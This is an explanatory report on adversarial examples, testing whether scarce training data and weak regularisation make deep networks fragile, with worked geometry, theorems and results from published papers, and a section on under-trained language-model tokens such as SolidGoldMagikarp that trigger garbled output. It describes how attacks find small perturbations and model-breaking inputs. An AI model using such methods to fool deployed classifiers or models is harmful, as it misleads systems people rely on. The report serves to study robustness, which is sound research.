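# Do too little data and weak regularisation make deep networks fragile, and does more labelled data help?

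## What is a poorly covered input region, and why might it make a network fragile?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are stacks of simple layers. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside those layers, until the outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. These networks do well on new pictures, but for almost any picture that a network labels correctly, someone who can inspect the network can find a change too small to notice that makes the label wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named these altered pictures adversarial examples. They are a practical concern as well as a scientific one. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers on training data and robustness,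 give the example of an altered stop sign that a car's vision system takes for a speed-limit sign.

One explanation for fragility is a shortage of labelled data. With too few examples, training puts too few constraints on the network, so its behaviour is more or less accidental in the large parts of the input space that the examples never reached. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists this idea among half a dozen rivals, including that networks are too nonlinear and that they are too linear, and says that none of them gives a simple account that an experiment could test. This criticism of the data-shortage explanation is partly fair, because "too few" and "never reached" need numbers before anyone can check them.

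### The terms

The input space is the set of all inputs a network can receive. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, uses colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and each number has 256 possible values, so the input space holds about $10^{7398}$ images. Nearly all of them look like static. Photographs of real things seem to lie near a much thinner set, called the data manifold. Changing the lighting, the viewpoint or the breed of dog moves an image along this manifold. A direction in which the training data hardly varies is called an off-manifold direction. The hypothesis that natural images lie near such a manifold is contested, though most researchers who work on images assume it is roughly right.

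A poorly covered region is a part of the input space, or of a network's representation of the input, that has no training example within a stated distance. A representation is the vector of internal activations that a layer produces from the input. Two pictures can be far apart in pixels but close together in a representation, or the reverse, so any claim about coverage is incomplete without the space in which distance is measured.

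An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although its true label stays the same. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. A norm measures the size of the change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the worst change anyone has found within the budget.

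The two can differ greatly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) used MNIST, which has 60,000 small grey training images of handwritten digits and a separate test set. The type of network they used misclassified about 1% of the test digits. A one-step attack that could change every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A better attack might have found more errors, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one.

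Ordinary training picks parameters θ that make the average loss $L$ (a number that grows as the output departs from the correct label) small on the training data. Adversarial training changes the target. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+r,\, y)\Big]$$

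Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its label, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of the data and $r$ the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the attack. In practice, the trainer starts from a random point within the attacker's limit, takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the point back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. The outer minimum is a normal training step on the altered input. This needs no new labels, since each altered image keeps the label of the original.

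Regularisation is any constraint or penalty that pushes training towards simpler or smoother functions. The most common kind is weight decay, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so training keeps a weight large only if that reduces the original loss enough to offset the penalty.

### Where the explanation came from

Szegedy and colleagues used optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. They succeeded for every network and image they tried. They thought these adversarial examples sat in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. In their closing discussion, they compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which have total length zero on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it.

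The claim that test inputs hardly ever hit these regions has decent support in the paper's own MNIST results. The size of a change was measured as the root-mean-square shift per pixel, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, deliberately chosen changes averaging 0.058 were enough to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on that network. The direction of the change therefore matters a great deal, and a test set is in effect a random sample that will almost never include the bad directions.

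The pockets idea did not explain why pockets would form. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that one can define a classifier that gives rational and irrational numbers different labels, but that nobody had explained why training would produce something so strange. Too little data and too little regularisation are possible causes, and Szegedy and colleagues ran experiments relevant to both.

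They trained three linear classifiers on MNIST that differed only in weight decay. The average shift needed to bring accuracy to zero was 0.062 at λ = 0.0001, 0.1 at λ = 0.01, and 0.14 at λ = 1, a setting they called extreme. Fooling the most heavily regularised model therefore took changes more than twice as large as fooling the least regularised one. But its test error was 20%, against 7.4%, and it still had an adversarial example for every training image. This is evidence that stronger weight decay makes a linear classifier harder to fool but less accurate. We can infer little about deep networks from it, because the researchers trained their networks with hidden layers only at very weak settings (λ between 0.000001 and 0.00001).

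In the other experiment, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples depend on the choice of training data. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two non-overlapping halves, trained two networks on one half and a third on the other, and tested each network on the adversarial examples made for the others. If the errors came only from the particular digits in the training set, they should not carry over between halves. At their original size, examples made for a network trained on the first half fooled the network trained on the second only 5 to 6% of the time, compared with a little over 2% for random noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes to size 0.1, the rates across the two halves rose to between 22% and 50%, while the rate for noise of that size stayed under 3%. They concluded that adversarial examples are not just a result of overfitting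 to a particular selection of training data.

Many readers took this as evidence against all explanations based on overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues went further and called insufficient regularisation an "unnecessary" explanation, because in their view a linear function of many inputs is already fragile. They had also tried weight decay on the first layer of an MNIST network. A coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong for the network to get below 5% error on its training set, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

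Four years later, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) gave the fullest defence of the explanation in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*. They argued that the capacity of networks had kept growing without regularisation to match, while the size and variety of the common datasets had stayed flat. This leaves networks a lot of room to express functions that the data cannot correct. They thought the field had dropped regularisation too early, after modest amounts of one kind of weight decay had failed to solve the problem completely. They also rejected the argument that errors shared between networks count against overfitting, because overfitting need not be random if everybody trains oversized models on the same datasets with the same procedure.

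That reply gives a good reason to expect two networks to share gaps. Two random halves of MNIST contain different digits, but the border pixels are blank in nearly every image in both, and any direction that one half leaves empty is most likely empty in the other too. The reply does not explain why two networks often fill the same gap in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple linear classifier adversarial examples made for a deep network. Where both models were wrong, the linear one predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Models whose behaviour is merely unconstrained by data should not agree that often, so something in the models or the training procedure must be making their errors similar.

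### How much of the space a dataset covers

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) uses a definition that lets us measure whether there are too few examples. A finite set of points is a δ-cover of a region if every location in the region lies within distance δ of one of the points. We can then ask how δ shrinks as the number of points grows.

Take a cube with sides of length 1 in $k$ dimensions and lay out $n$ points on a regular grid. There are $n^{1/k}$ points along each side, so neighbouring points are about $n^{-1/k}$ apart. The worst-served locations are the centres of the grid cells, at $\sqrt{k}/2$ times the spacing from the nearest point, which gives

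$$\delta = \frac{\sqrt{k}}{2}\, n^{-1/k}.$$

Halving the spacing, or halving δ, takes $2^k$ times as many points. CIFAR-10 has fifty thousand training points, and fifty million is a thousand times as many.

| Dimension $k$ | Spacing with 50,000 points | Spacing with 50 million points | Extra data needed to halve the spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.41 | about 1 million times |
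| 30 | 0.70 | 0.55 | about 1 billion times |
| 43 | 0.78 | 0.66 | about 9 trillion times |

In ten dimensions, a thousand times as much data halves the spacing. In thirty dimensions it shrinks the spacing by only about a fifth, and even that overstates the benefit, because a cube in thirty dimensions has over a billion corners and fifty million points are too few to put one at each. A better layout than a grid would not help much, because each point covers a ball whose volume is proportional to $\delta^k$, and the balls have to fill the cube in any arrangement. Real datasets are closer to random samples, which cover the cube less evenly than a grid does.

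Which row of the table applies to real images depends on their intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe the dataset, however many pixels the images have. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates this from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. In a set of dimension $m$, the number of neighbours within a given radius grows like the radius to the power $m$, so $m$ can be estimated from the ratios between successive distances. Depending on the number of neighbours used, the estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each at the usual size.

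These estimates are uncertain, and the higher ones are probably too low. Pope and colleagues tested the method on artificial photographs from an image generator in which they could fix how many input variables were free to change. With 10 free variables, the estimates were close to 10, but with 64 or 128 they were between 20 and 32. The true dimension can be lower than the number of free variables, so the method may have underestimated it by less than these figures suggest. When they added noise to CIFAR-10 that must have given it at least 256 dimensions, the estimates were 20 to 28. Other estimators give values from 7 to 96 for the unaltered CIFAR-10 images, although Pope and colleagues found that those methods did badly on the artificial images. The true dimension of ImageNet could therefore be well above the estimate of 43, and a higher dimension makes extra data less useful for coverage.

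Extra pixels are less of a problem for standard accuracy. Pope and colleagues trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in the artificial photographs, and the number of examples needed for a given test error rose with the intrinsic dimension. That number hardly changed when they enlarged the images from 16 pixels a side to 256. A network that only has to be right on the manifold does not need more examples to cover the empty pixel space around it.

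An attacker can leave the manifold, however. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell observe that a robust classifier must be right everywhere within ε of the manifold, in a tube that has as many dimensions as the pixel space. For a ten-dimensional cube of side 1 inside the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, and a radius of 1, a grid of 1,024 points covers the cube, whereas their lower bound for covering the tube around it is about 28 trillion points. The cube is a toy example, and real perturbation budgets are much smaller than the extent of the data, but it illustrates how many more points the tube can require. Collecting more photographs slowly narrows the gaps between neighbouring photographs along the manifold, but hardly narrows those in the off-manifold directions.

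### From gaps to fragility

Every dataset that anyone could collect leaves most of the input space uncovered. This is equally true for models that are not fragile, so poor coverage cannot be the whole explanation for fragility. In an example from Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, two classes of data lie on two flat parallel sheets, a distance of 2 apart, and an attacker can move any point by up to 0.5. A classifier labels each input by copying the label of the nearest training point. If every location on the sheets has a training point of its own class within distance 1, this classifier is correct everywhere the attacker can reach, even though the training points cover almost none of that region's volume. On the same data, a method that behaves arbitrarily outside small balls around its training points would have adversarial examples almost everywhere.

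Adversarial examples can lie close to training images, which is a further problem for the simplest explanation, that a network fails on inputs far from anything it has seen. Szegedy and colleagues measured several of their distortions on training images. A shift of 0.058 per pixel over 784 pixels is a Euclidean distance of about 1.6, so each of those adversarial examples was that close to a correctly labelled training image. The explanation can hold only if the distance that counts as "covered" is smaller than the attacker's budget, or if coverage is measured separately in each direction. Xiong and colleagues do report that adversarial examples are common in low-density regions of the data and that denser classes have higher robust accuracy. Those are correlations, mostly from image datasets, and low density may occur alongside other things that make a class hard.

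So the explanation must also cover what the network does between and beside its training examples. This behaviour can be bounded using the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds for the layers of AlexNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier, and got values between 2.75 and 11, whose product is roughly 790,000. They noted that a bound this loose allows large changes in output over tiny distances but doesn't prove that any occur. A small bound would have ruled them out. They suggested penalising the bounds during training, which would directly regularise the network's behaviour away from its examples.

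Put this way, the explanation comes apart into three claims that experiments can test.

1. Scarcity leaves gaps. At the scale of the attacker's budget, the training data leaves poorly covered regions right next to natural inputs, and the adversarial examples lie in them.
2. Weak regularisation lets the network's function vary wildly inside those gaps. If so, stronger regularisation on the same data should force the attacker to make larger changes.
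3. More labelled data removes the fragility. If so, ordinary training on a bigger dataset, with nothing else altered, should raise robust accuracy and not only standard accuracy.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. Galloway and colleagues accept the first two but reject the third. They argue that in high dimensions the space away from the data will never be explored, so it is better to limit what the network can express there. Adversarial training is a different remedy that deliberately places labelled points inside the gaps. If it works better with more data, that is not evidence that ordinary training would too.

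The 2013 experiments give an early hint about the third claim. Networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on 30,000 digits, misclassified images after average shifts of 0.058 and 0.062. The same design trained on all 60,000 digits did so at 0.058. Doubling the data cut the test error from about 2% to 1.64% but made the network no harder to attack. The comparison is rough, since the researchers attacked test images in one case and training images in the other. Doubling the data also improves coverage very little. In ten dimensions, it shrinks the spacing between points by 7%.

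## What does a network do in regions where it has no training data?

In two-layer ReLU networks, a simple kind of network, training leaves the weights at their random starting values in directions where the training data never varies. The network's response to changes in those directions therefore depends on those random values. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved this and worked out how strong the response is in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*.

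### Weights that training never changes

Their network has a single hidden layer of $m$ units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output adds up the results with fixed positive or negative signs:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\; w_i^\top x), \qquad u_i = \pm\frac{1}{\sqrt m}.$$

The sign of the network's output determines the predicted class. Training adjusts only the weight vectors $w_i$, whose coordinates are initialised randomly with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. Every training input lies in a subspace $P$, such as a plane through the origin, with ℓ dimensions perpendicular to it. The data does not vary at all in these perpendicular directions, so they are strictly off-manifold.

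One step of gradient descent with step size η changes each weight vector like this:

$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i + \eta \sum_{j} g_j\, y_j\, u_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i^\top x_j > 0]\; x_j$$

Here $y_j$ is the label (+1 or −1), $g_j$ is a positive number that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the right answer, and the bracketed term is 1 if the unit is active on that input and 0 if not. Everything in front of $x_j$ is a single number, so the update is a sum of multiples of training inputs, which all lie in $P$, and the update therefore lies in $P$ too. Training never changes the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$, which keeps its random initial value. That part doesn't affect the training loss, because its dot product with every training input is zero.

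### An example in three dimensions

Suppose a network has four hidden units and all its training inputs have a third coordinate of zero, so they lie in a horizontal plane. The training points include A = (4, 0, 0) in the positive class and B = (−4, 0, 0) in the negative class. Their second coordinates are zero, so each unit's second weight has no effect on them. The weights below are invented, but the third weights are a typical size for random starting values.

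| Hidden unit | Output weight | First weight (trained) | Third weight (untrained) | Value at A | Value 2.5 above A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +½ | 0.9 | −0.7 | 3.6 | 1.85 |
| 2 | +½ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −½ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 | −½ | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The output is +2 at A and −2 at B, so the network classifies both correctly. Moving A straight out of the plane lowers the output by 0.9 per unit of height, so the label flips at a height of about 2.2. An attacker who moves A towards B within the plane has to travel 4 units to flip it. The route out of the plane is therefore just over half as long, even though it takes the input further from every example of the other class.

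This depends on which signs the leftover weights happen to have. If the third weight of unit 2 were +0.5, two of the terms would partly cancel, and the label would flip only at a height of 5. An attacker with a single spare direction is limited to the signs set by the random initialisation, but one with thousands can choose a combination of directions in which the leftover weights all push the same way.

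Melamed and colleagues tested a version of this example in an experiment with 25 points on a plane in three dimensions. Under ordinary training, the boundary between the classes passed close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the plane. It moved away when they started from smaller weights or added a penalty on large weights. The experiment illustrates the theory, but the theorems guarantee little about it, because with one spare direction the bound on the slope is guaranteed to hold with a probability of only 6%.

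### What the theorems establish

The guarantee gets much better as spare directions are added. The leftover part of each weight vector has a squared length of about $\ell/d$. If $k$ of the $m$ units are active on an input, their leftover parts add up like random vectors, which gives a slope in the off-manifold directions whose square is about $k\ell/(md)$. Melamed and colleagues proved that the slope is at least

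$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$. They also calculated that 216 directions hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. If we treat the other 2,856 directions as completely empty and assume that half of the units are active, the slope is at least 0.48. An output of 5, which corresponds to more than 99% confidence, would then reach zero after a change with an $L_2$ length of about 10 or less, provided the slope held all the way. An input with 3,072 values of around 1 has a length of about 55.

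A steep slope at one point does not guarantee that the label flips, so Melamed and colleagues proved a second theorem showing that a small change to the input does flip it. The same direction works for every input in $P$, though its sign may differ between inputs. But the proof requires ℓ to be at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, only networks with eight hidden units or fewer can meet that condition. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their proof technique, which seems likely, but for networks of realistic width they have proved that the slope is steep, not that a small change flips the label.

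They also tested the mechanism in a three-layer network, which the theorems do not cover. One dataset was random points on a sphere of 28 dimensions inside a 784-dimensional space, and the other was MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. They divided the first layer's starting weights by increasingly large factors, trained the network, and attacked 200 points each time. With smaller starting weights, attacks off the subspace needed larger changes to succeed, but attacks confined to it were almost unaffected. This is good evidence that leftover starting weights cause the off-manifold weakness, at least when the data lies in a subspace.

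It is less clear how far this carries over to photographs. The last 5% of CIFAR-10's variance is small but not zero, so training still changes the corresponding weights, but slowly. Image classifiers also usually begin with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the picture. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and patches of photographs almost certainly vary in all 27 directions, so no part of that layer's weights stays fixed during training. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks and curved manifolds as open questions.

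The theorem also has trouble explaining why adversarial examples transfer between networks. In the theorem, the direction that fools a network is built entirely from its random starting weights, so two networks with different random starts should have unrelated weak directions. Shu, Xi and Kamhoua (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Response Surface and Uncertainty Regions*, tested transfer on MNIST. They define an uncertainty region as the set of inputs on which networks with the same design and training data, but different random seeds, disagree. Starting from one image of a 1, they made adversarial examples for one network and tried them on nine others. The examples from the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change, fooled none of the nine. But another attack's examples, which the first network classified as a 2, fooled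 each of the others at least 62% of the time, and a third attack's examples, classified as a 5, fooled all nine every time.

One starting image is very little evidence. Still, frozen random weights could explain why some examples failed to transfer. They don't explain why others did transfer, or why Szegedy and colleagues found errors that carried over between networks trained on different halves of MNIST.

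### More off-manifold directions, more places to fail

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call the number of off-manifold directions the codimension, and argue that networks become more fragile as it grows. To test this while keeping the classification task the same, they placed two circles, of radius 1 and 3, in a plane and embedded the plane in spaces of increasing dimension. They trained networks to tell the circles apart using 1,000 points from each, which is dense enough that a lack of data along the manifold is very unlikely to explain any fragility. Robust accuracy under two standard attacks, averaged over 20 retrainings, fell steadily as they added dimensions.

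They also found that, with ten off-manifold directions, 97% of the adversarial changes were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with about 41% of random directions. The figures for 100 and 500 off-manifold directions, 96% and 93%, are much weaker evidence, because in so many dimensions most random directions are also nearly perpendicular to the circle.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that adversarial training leaves most of this gap unfilled, because the balls it protects around the training points occupy only a small part of the tube around the manifold. In their experiments, the two parallel sheets, again 2 apart, are squares 20 units wide with 450 training points in a grid. Balls of radius 1 around those points cover both sheets completely. By their formula, the same balls fill at most 29% of the volume of the surrounding tube with 10 off-manifold directions, 3.5%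 with 100 and 0.7% with 500.

A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, does not have this difficulty. Each training point's label extends far out from the sheet, until a training point on the other sheet is closer. The advantage in sample size follows from Pythagoras' theorem. If an input is at height ε above one sheet, and the nearest training point is a distance δ away along the sheet, then the distance from the input to that point is $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+\delta^2}$.

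- The nearest-neighbour rule is sure to be right if this is at most $2-\varepsilon$, the distance to the other sheet. So it needs $\delta \le 2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$.
- An idealised adversarial trainer, guaranteed to be right only within distance 1 of a training point, needs $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+\delta^2}\le 1$, so $\delta \le \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$.

The trainer's permitted gap is smaller by a factor of $2/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}$, which is at least $\sqrt 2$ for budgets up to 1. The number of points needed to cover a manifold of dimension $k$ grows as $\delta^{-k}$, so the trainer needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many examples. That is 32 times as many in ten dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in twenty. The exponent depends on the dimension of the manifold, not on the number of off-manifold directions.

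The proof allows the trained model to do anything outside the balls. Real networks extrapolate somehow, perhaps well, so the theorem compares guarantees and does not predict how a given network will behave. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore trained networks adversarially on the two sheets. Attacks within the size limit used in training still succeeded, and they needed smaller changes as the codimension grew. Raising the sample from 450 points to 1,682 and then to 6,498 made the networks more robust, especially when the codimension was low. Even with the largest sample, they were less robust than the nearest-neighbour rule, which was perfect with 450 points.

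They read this as confirmation of the theory, but the result goes beyond what the theory predicts. For two-dimensional sheets, the formula gives a ratio between 2 and 4, but here a shortage remained even with 14 times the data. So the trained networks must also have fallen short of the idealised trainer.

On MNIST the comparison is less one-sided. When each pixel could change by up to 0.5, an attack designed for an adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 0%, while the nearest-neighbour rule kept 78% accuracy on the same images. An attack that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed for the nearest-neighbour rule worked on that rule but not on the network. Some of the resulting images had started to look like the wrong digit to a human, so it isn't clear that the rule was making a mistake.

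### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU classifiers generally become more confident, rather than less, far from the training data. Unlike the results of Melamed and colleagues, their theorem covers deep networks, including convolutional ones.

A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. So if we multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each score changes linearly with the multiplier, and the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit. The softmax function, which turns scores into confidences by exponentiating them and dividing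 by their total, then gives the top class a confidence that approaches 100%. The only condition is that no two classes have identical slopes in that region, and identical slopes are very unlikely in a normally trained network.

The four-unit network above behaves the same way if we keep moving upwards. At a height of 50 above A, its output is −28.8, so its confidence that the input belongs with B is within one part in a trillion of 100%. No training point is within 50 units, and the untrained weights determine the answer.

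Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, does not help, because the gap still grows without limit. A radial basis function network avoids the problem because each of its scores is a sum of bumps that are centred on the training points and fade with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that far from the data, this network spreads its confidence almost evenly over the classes. Both kinds of network lack data in the same places, so the overconfidence comes from how ReLU networks extrapolate.

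Pixel values have an upper limit, so images cannot be scaled up forever and the theorem does not apply directly to them, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. For images, they instead ran experiments in which they trained networks to be unsure about noise. Adding random noise images to the training data was not enough, because the networks still gave confident answers to slightly altered versions of the noise. Scattering examples in an empty region thus had mostly local effects, as one would expect from the coverage argument. Confidence fell much more when the researchers searched around each noise image for the input that drew the most confident answer and trained the network to be unsure about it. This did not hurt accuracy on the original task, and it also lowered confidence on pictures from unrelated datasets.

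### Errors on the manifold and errors off it

If more photographs mainly fill gaps along the manifold, they should remove the adversarial examples on it but few of those off it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) designed an experiment to separate the two cases in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*.

It is difficult to know where the manifold is. For one dataset, they constructed it by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They approximated it with one image generator per class for EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CelebA (faces, which the networks had to label male or female). They then trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, five networks for each training set size, and attacked the networks in two ways.

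The regular attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The on-manifold attack instead changed the generator's input, a short list of numbers describing the picture, from which the generator produced a new picture. The resulting changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, made visual sense and were considerably harder to find than those from the regular attack.

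Increasing the number of training images 160-fold lowered both the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack. Except in adversarially trained networks, it barely changed the success rate of the regular attack, which moves images off the manifold.

The first half of that result is close to true by definition. On-manifold adversarial examples are images that could have come from the data distribution, so a network that misclassifies them is making ordinary test errors, as Stutz and colleagues point out. The link was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which they attribute to the generator's imperfect images.

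The second half is more informative, but 0.3 is a large budget for attacking an undefended network, and a success rate near its maximum cannot show much improvement. They partly addressed this on CelebA by also measuring the average size of the successful changes, and reached the same conclusion.

They also found that regular adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at a right angle. As with the circles, a random change to a picture with hundreds of pixels would also leave at nearly a right angle, so this finding shows where the examples lie but not why they fool the network. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* adds that this earlier work, including the geometric argument about codimension, relied on synthetic data and small datasets. An experiment on two spheres in 500 dimensions had also found adversarial examples on the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell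 describe those spheres as under-sampled, and if so, errors along the manifold are to be expected.

### Vocabulary that a language model hardly ever saw

Large language models in real use provide an unusually clear example of an untrained direction. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first represents each token as a stored vector called an embedding. Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text, so some tokens have almost no training examples. The best-known such token is SolidGoldMagikarp, which made some models produce strange or garbled output.

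Choosing a token is mathematically the same as feeding the network a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place. A token that never occurs is therefore an input coordinate that is zero throughout training, like the third coordinate in the example above. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this to find such tokens from the weights alone. In models with separate input and output embeddings, only weight decay can change the input embedding of an unseen token. It either shrinks towards zero or keeps its small starting value, so an unusually short embedding indicates an unseen token.

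Models that use the same embeddings for input and output need another method, because training adjusts every output embedding at every step and pushes those of unused tokens in a common direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of tokens they knew were unused, then looked for other embeddings that pointed the same way.

They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, leaving out tokens that normal text cannot produce. They gave the model prompts that would make it repeat an ordinary token, and counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

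| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

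All the models Land and Bartolo tested had some under-trained tokens, typically 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. OLMo's developers could supply counts of how often each token occurred in training, and the embedding measures followed those counts closely, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. When Land and Bartolo ran the repetition test on nearly the whole OLMo vocabulary, 191 tokens failed, and 175 of them were on the 2% shortlist.

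The first two rows of the table are close to a controlled comparison. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use essentially the same vocabulary, which was built from GPT-NeoX's training text. OLMo was trained on different text and has almost 18 times as many failures as GPT-NeoX. Similarly, GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary and has three times as many failures as GPT-2 XL. The models differ in other ways too, but a mismatch between vocabulary and training data is the obvious explanation.

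The weights also match the theory for two-layer networks. In GPT-NeoX, weight decay applied only to weights in use at that step, and the embeddings of unseen tokens stayed short but clearly above zero in length. In OLMo v1.7, it applied to all embeddings, and those of unseen tokens shrank almost to nothing. The tokens were still not usable, since 178 of them failed the test. Weight decay can remove a random response, but the model still has no data to learn the right one from.

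These failures show that training can leave a direction untouched even in a model with billions of parameters. The failures are not strictly adversarial examples, because swapping in a strange token is not a small change to an input. Untouched directions are easy to find in the embedding layer, where every token has its own labelled row. Deeper layers have no such labels, and if a network stores many features in overlapping directions, known as superposition, those layers may have no single direction that is empty.

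## Can stronger regularisation make up for missing data?

Weight decay can shrink the random weights that training leaves behind in directions where the data never varies. For a linear classifier, we can calculate exactly how much this protects it.

### The margin of a linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score $s = w^\top x + b$ and predicts a class from its sign. Suppose an attacker may move each pixel by up to ε. Moving pixel $i$ shifts the score by at most $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and the attacker can get the full amount from every pixel at once by moving each one in the harmful direction. The total shift is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The label flips when this shift equals the size of the score, so the smallest change that flips it is

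$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

Suppose three pixels have values (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and weights (2, −1, 0.5), and $b = -0.5$. The score is 1.3 and the absolute weights sum to 3.5, so the attacker has to move each pixel by 0.37. If we add 1,000 border pixels that are blank in every image, each with a leftover weight of −0.01, the score and the accuracy on normal images stay the same. But the absolute weights now sum to 13.5, so a change of 0.096 per pixel is enough.

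Weight decay would remove the thousand leftover weights without raising the training loss, and restore the margin of 0.37. Regularisation makes up for the missing data here because small weights happen to be right for the border pixels, which a good classifier should ignore.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the weights

Logistic regression is a linear classifier trained with the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m = y(w^\top x+b)$ is the margin and the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The worst change within the budget lowers every margin by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Adversarial training therefore minimises the first expression below, while ordinary $L_1$ regularisation minimises the second.

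$$\log\!\left(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\right) \qquad\qquad \log\!\left(1+e^{-m}\right)+\lambda\|w\|_1$$

This comparison comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The formula printed there multiplies the penalty by the label, which would reward large weights for one of the two classes. This report uses the corrected version from *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018).

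Where the penalty is placed matters because the loss flattens once an example has a large margin. When ε and λ are both 0.1 and $\|w\|_1$ is 3.5, a single example's pull towards smaller weights is as follows.

| Margin of the example | Pull from adversarial training | Pull from the added $L_1$ penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (misclassified) | 0.079 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 | 0.028 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.1 |

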